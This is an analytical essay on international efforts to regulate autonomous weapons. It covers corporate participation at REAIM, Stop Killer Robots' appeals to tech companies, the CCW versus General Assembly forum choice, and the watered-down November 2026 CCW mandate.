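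Supporters of an open format can also argue that it lets critics question companies in public, which they cannot do when a company meets a defence ministry alone. REAIM has only partly allowed this. Its panels brought companies and critics to the same event, but UNIDIR and the UN human rights office held their A Coruña roundtable with industry behind closed doors, under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This may have led companies to speak more frankly about misuse and gaps in testing, but nobody outside the room can hold them to what they said.

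The same open format lets the campaign take part. Spain invited proposals from civil society as well as business, and the programme listed Minor on a panel about autonomous weapons. This access is a real advantage for the coalition, because states have shut its members out of some CCW sessions in Geneva. But the campaign was less prominent than the companies. Minor's panel had 40 minutes, with a second part later that morning, while the exhibition ran all day on both days. The hosts could meet a good part of the campaign's objection by keeping company engineers on the panels and dropping the exhibition, since engineers can explain how a system works without a sales display.

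### The campaign's own appeals to companies

Stop Killer Robots does not avoid the technology industry. Genève internationale's *Stop Killer Robots* describes tech workers as part of the movement, and the campaign's website has a section on them.

CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the campaign also joined Amnesty International, Access Now and many others in a statement addressed partly to companies. The signatories asked technology companies to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the process of finding, analysing, approving and attacking a target. The request covered decision support systems and large language models as well as weapons. APC's *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that supply the US military. The signatories said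 companies that could not prevent or reduce the risk of contributing to violations of international law should not sign such supply contracts or fulfil existing ones.

The signatories also rejected the idea behind much of the REAIM discussion, that better engineering and procedures can make these systems acceptable. They argued that no technical or procedural fix could currently prevent the harm, and repeated the campaign's earlier point about nominal human approval. If they are right, developers' technical knowledge is less useful to the negotiations than the hosts think. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) took the more conditional position at the UN exchange that month that companies should stop supplying AI for the use of force until international rules and effective safeguards were in place.

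This appeal is in some tension with the campaign's criticism of voluntary commitments. A company that stops selling targeting software at campaigners' request can start again next year, and a competitor may take the contract in the meantime. But the campaign also wants binding law, so it can reasonably treat restraint by companies as a stopgap.

Asking a company to stop selling a product is also quite different from inviting it to help decide which products should be legal. The campaign therefore generally objects to corporate influence over norms, not to all contact with companies. Its statement on Palantir goes further and treats the company's growing presence at these meetings as a problem in itself. The word "normalisation" in the title suggests a concern that officials who regularly meet Palantir as a contributor to AI governance may come to see it as an ordinary participant, even if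 it never changes any text. That is plausible but hard to test, because a researcher would have to show that officials became less willing to restrict the company's products after meeting it in this role.

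## The choice between the UN General Assembly and the Geneva talks

REAIM could not make law even if no companies took part, because it can only invite governments to endorse a text. Stop Killer Robots wants states to negotiate in a forum that can produce a treaty. The two UN options are the CCW in Geneva and the General Assembly in New York. The campaign favoured the Assembly in 2024. In 2025 and 2026 it also pressed the CCW for a negotiating mandate, and by then it cared more about starting negotiations than about where they took place.

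### How each forum decides

Under the CCW's consensus rule, if one of the 128 parties refuses to negotiate a protocol, the others have to drop the proposal or rewrite it until that party accepts. The General Assembly votes instead, and abstentions do not count towards the result. The Assembly adopted its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, whereas in Geneva one objection from a CCW party would have stopped the text.

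The contrast was sharper in the autumn of 2026. On 29 October the First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), so at most 30 of the 193 UN members voted against, abstained or did not vote. Three weeks later in Geneva, objections from a few states, above all Russia, led to the removal of the commitment to negotiate from a text that most CCW parties had been ready to accept.

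This comparison makes the Assembly look somewhat better than it is, because governments find it easier to vote for a resolution than to commit to a treaty. The campaign counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument, well below 163. Even so, 130 votes would probably be enough to open negotiations. The Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the votes cast, or 129 if every member votes for or against.

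But the Assembly cannot make a state take part in negotiations or join the resulting treaty. States are also free not to join a CCW protocol, yet the consensus rule lets Russia prevent other CCW parties from negotiating one.

### Why the campaign lost patience with Geneva

In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before such lasers had come into wide use. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have often cited this protocol as a model. But the parties adopted their most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, in 2003 and have not added one since.

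The CCW has produced reports on autonomous weapons but no rules. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, many states wanted to begin treaty negotiations, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference gave the Group of Governmental Experts ten more days of meetings and told it to "elaborate" possible measures by consensus. In November 2023 the parties gave the group up to 20 days over the next two years to formulate elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) pointed out that they did not tell the group to negotiate a protocol. Human Rights Watch blamed a handful of major military powers for repeatedly using the consensus rule to block proposals for such negotiations.

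Many of the governments that sent their views to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 also complained that the expert group had made no notable progress after years of deliberation, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

The consensus rule also affects who can watch the talks. The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure then forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, according to the Reuters report *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Chronicle.lu, 2026). By Friday, diplomats were rewriting the crucial paragraph behind closed doors, and campaigners who had followed the talks for more than a decade depended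 on what delegates told them in the corridors.

### Treaties made outside a blocked forum

The campaign's case for going elsewhere rests largely on three earlier treaties. In May 1996 the CCW's parties finished revising their protocol on landmines without banning anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa to sign a ban by the end of 1997, and 122 states did so that December. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions after a CCW review conference declined in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Both processes took place outside the UN, and no opponent had a veto.

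Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons used the General Assembly. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a treaty prohibiting them. The negotiating conference adopted the treaty the following July, by 122 votes to 1. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty.

These negotiations were fast partly because most participating states had already agreed on what to prohibit. States that want an autonomous weapons treaty have agreed on less. They broadly accept the two-tier approach but have not agreed to the campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people, and changing forums would not by itself resolve that disagreement.

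The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional arms, may be a closer guide to what could happen next. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. States can therefore still adopt text drafted in Geneva after a veto there, if enough governments are willing to take it to another forum.

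### The General Assembly's resolutions

The Assembly has not yet used its votes on autonomous weapons in this way. In its first three resolutions on the subject, it asked for reports, talks and progress in Geneva. The table shows the votes for and against each resolution, and the abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | The Secretary-General should gather views and report |
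| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | States should hold consultations in New York |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | CCW parties should complete the elements of an instrument |

The campaign welcomed the first resolution even though it did not call for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2023) thought the resolution had brought energy to the discussions and opened them to all UN members. Before the Seoul REAIM summit in September 2024, the campaign asked for a resolution that autumn mandating treaty negotiations. Governments agreed only to consultations. The consultations still mattered, because more than 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW, and the 2024 resolution provided for talks in New York that included all states for the first time, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) noted.

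After the consultations in New York in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet there again and prepare a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The Assembly instead adopted resolution 80/57, which asked the CCW's parties to finish the expert group's work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiation", wording that Stop Killer Robots (2025) highlighted when the First Committee approved the draft. The campaign now looked to the CCW's 2026 review conference to launch negotiations. By then the United States was voting against the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, as Russia had done from the start.

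Most of the governments leading the effort pursued it in both forums. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were among the sponsors listed in the draft of the 2025 resolution, and a year later the same six and Panama proposed negotiations at the CCW. They probably hoped that large majorities in New York would make obstruction in Geneva more embarrassing. Many of their supporters may also have preferred talks that included the main military powers, as long as those talks had some chance of success.

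### The August 2026 briefing

Before the review conference, Stop Killer Robots set out its position in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments. It asked the CCW's parties to agree a mandate to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons and thought one year would be enough. It told states that the exact procedure or forum was "less important than starting the process itself", and that if some of them did not want to take part, the others should go ahead without them.

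The campaign had some reason to try Geneva again. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft text. By August 2026, more than 70 had said so, including 66 CCW parties. The draft did not contain the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that the campaign considers essential, and the campaign worried that the talks' growing focus on compliance with existing law was drawing attention away from meaningful human control. It still supported the draft as a starting point and wanted states to add the ban during negotiations.

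The briefing also described a way round the consensus rule inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views and, if a majority agree, must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the draft.

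This margin is very thin, because the proposal would fail if two governments changed their minds. A government that is ready to negotiate may still not want to force a conference over the objections of Washington and Moscow. Article 8 also provides for adopting a new protocol in the same manner as the Convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. The route would get negotiations started, but opponents could argue that they still had a veto over the final text.

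### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report in September. The campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of having tried to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report went to the review conference, where the main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a faster, one-year timetable. Halfway through the week, the campaign published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Reuters put support for binding rules at around 100 countries.

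*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on private remarks by delegates, but news agencies' accounts agree with his on the main points. By Thursday evening the operative wording was in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon the draft mentioned a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.

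Overnight, supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a binding result. The text first referred to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument without that presumption. At about 2 a.m. it still provided for negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

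The parties agreed early on Saturday 21 November to elaborate an international instrument by consensus over the next two years, 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it would be legally binding. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), conference president Julien Thöni confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He still expected the talks to determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, so the two-tier approach may survive without appearing in the mandate.

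Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" that failed to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument. That is accurate, though the mandate is a little stronger than the earlier ones. The parties asked for possible measures in 2021, elements of an instrument in 2023, and now the instrument itself. According to the Associated Press, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see the glass as half empty. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. States will now work until 2028 on a text that may not be a treaty, and any party can block it at the end.

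Other advocates called on states to leave the Geneva talks. Max Tegmark, in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), urged frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots was more cautious in the remarks that AFP, AP and Reuters carried, criticising the delay but not calling for a process outside the CCW. Such a call would be consistent with its August briefing, in which it had already told willing states to go ahead without the rest.

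### A treaty without the major military powers

The United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed binding rules in Geneva. If they stayed out of a treaty made elsewhere, it would mostly bind countries with few or no autonomous weapons, and it would do nothing directly about Russian drones in Ukraine. This is the main practical argument for keeping the talks in the CCW, and the landmine talks of the 1990s support it. The revised protocol of 1996 disappointed campaigners, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined it and accepted limits on how they use mines, while none of them joined the Ottawa ban.

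Supporters of a treaty reply that a ban can stigmatise a weapon even among states that reject it. The Ottawa treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States did not join, but it stopped producing anti-personnel mines in 1997 and hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War. It never joined the ban on cluster munitions either, yet Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because the political climate had made sales hard to approve. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly affect producers by closing export markets and making banks and allied armies reluctant to be involved.

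The stigma has been weaker in wartime. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty, and they wanted mines to help defend themselves against it. The landmine treaty constrained these governments while they belonged to it, and they had to give six months' notice and publicly defend their decision to leave. But they left when they thought mines might matter to their survival.

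Autonomous weapons would probably put more strain on a treaty than mines did. Many armies had come to see anti-personnel mines as old weapons of limited value, but autonomy is becoming more useful. For instance, it lets a drone finish an attack after jamming has cut its link to the operator. A government that expects to fight Russia has little reason to give that up while Russia keeps it. The nuclear ban treaty is a discouraging comparison. It covers weapons that their owners consider vital, and no owner has given up a warhead because of it.

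Stigma also depends on outsiders being able to tell who has broken the rule. Investigators can identify a mine from its fragments, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether it struck autonomously or under an operator's control, and a software change could switch the same drone from one to the other. A state accused of using a banned weapon could say that a person had approved the strike, and few outsiders could prove otherwise without access to its records.
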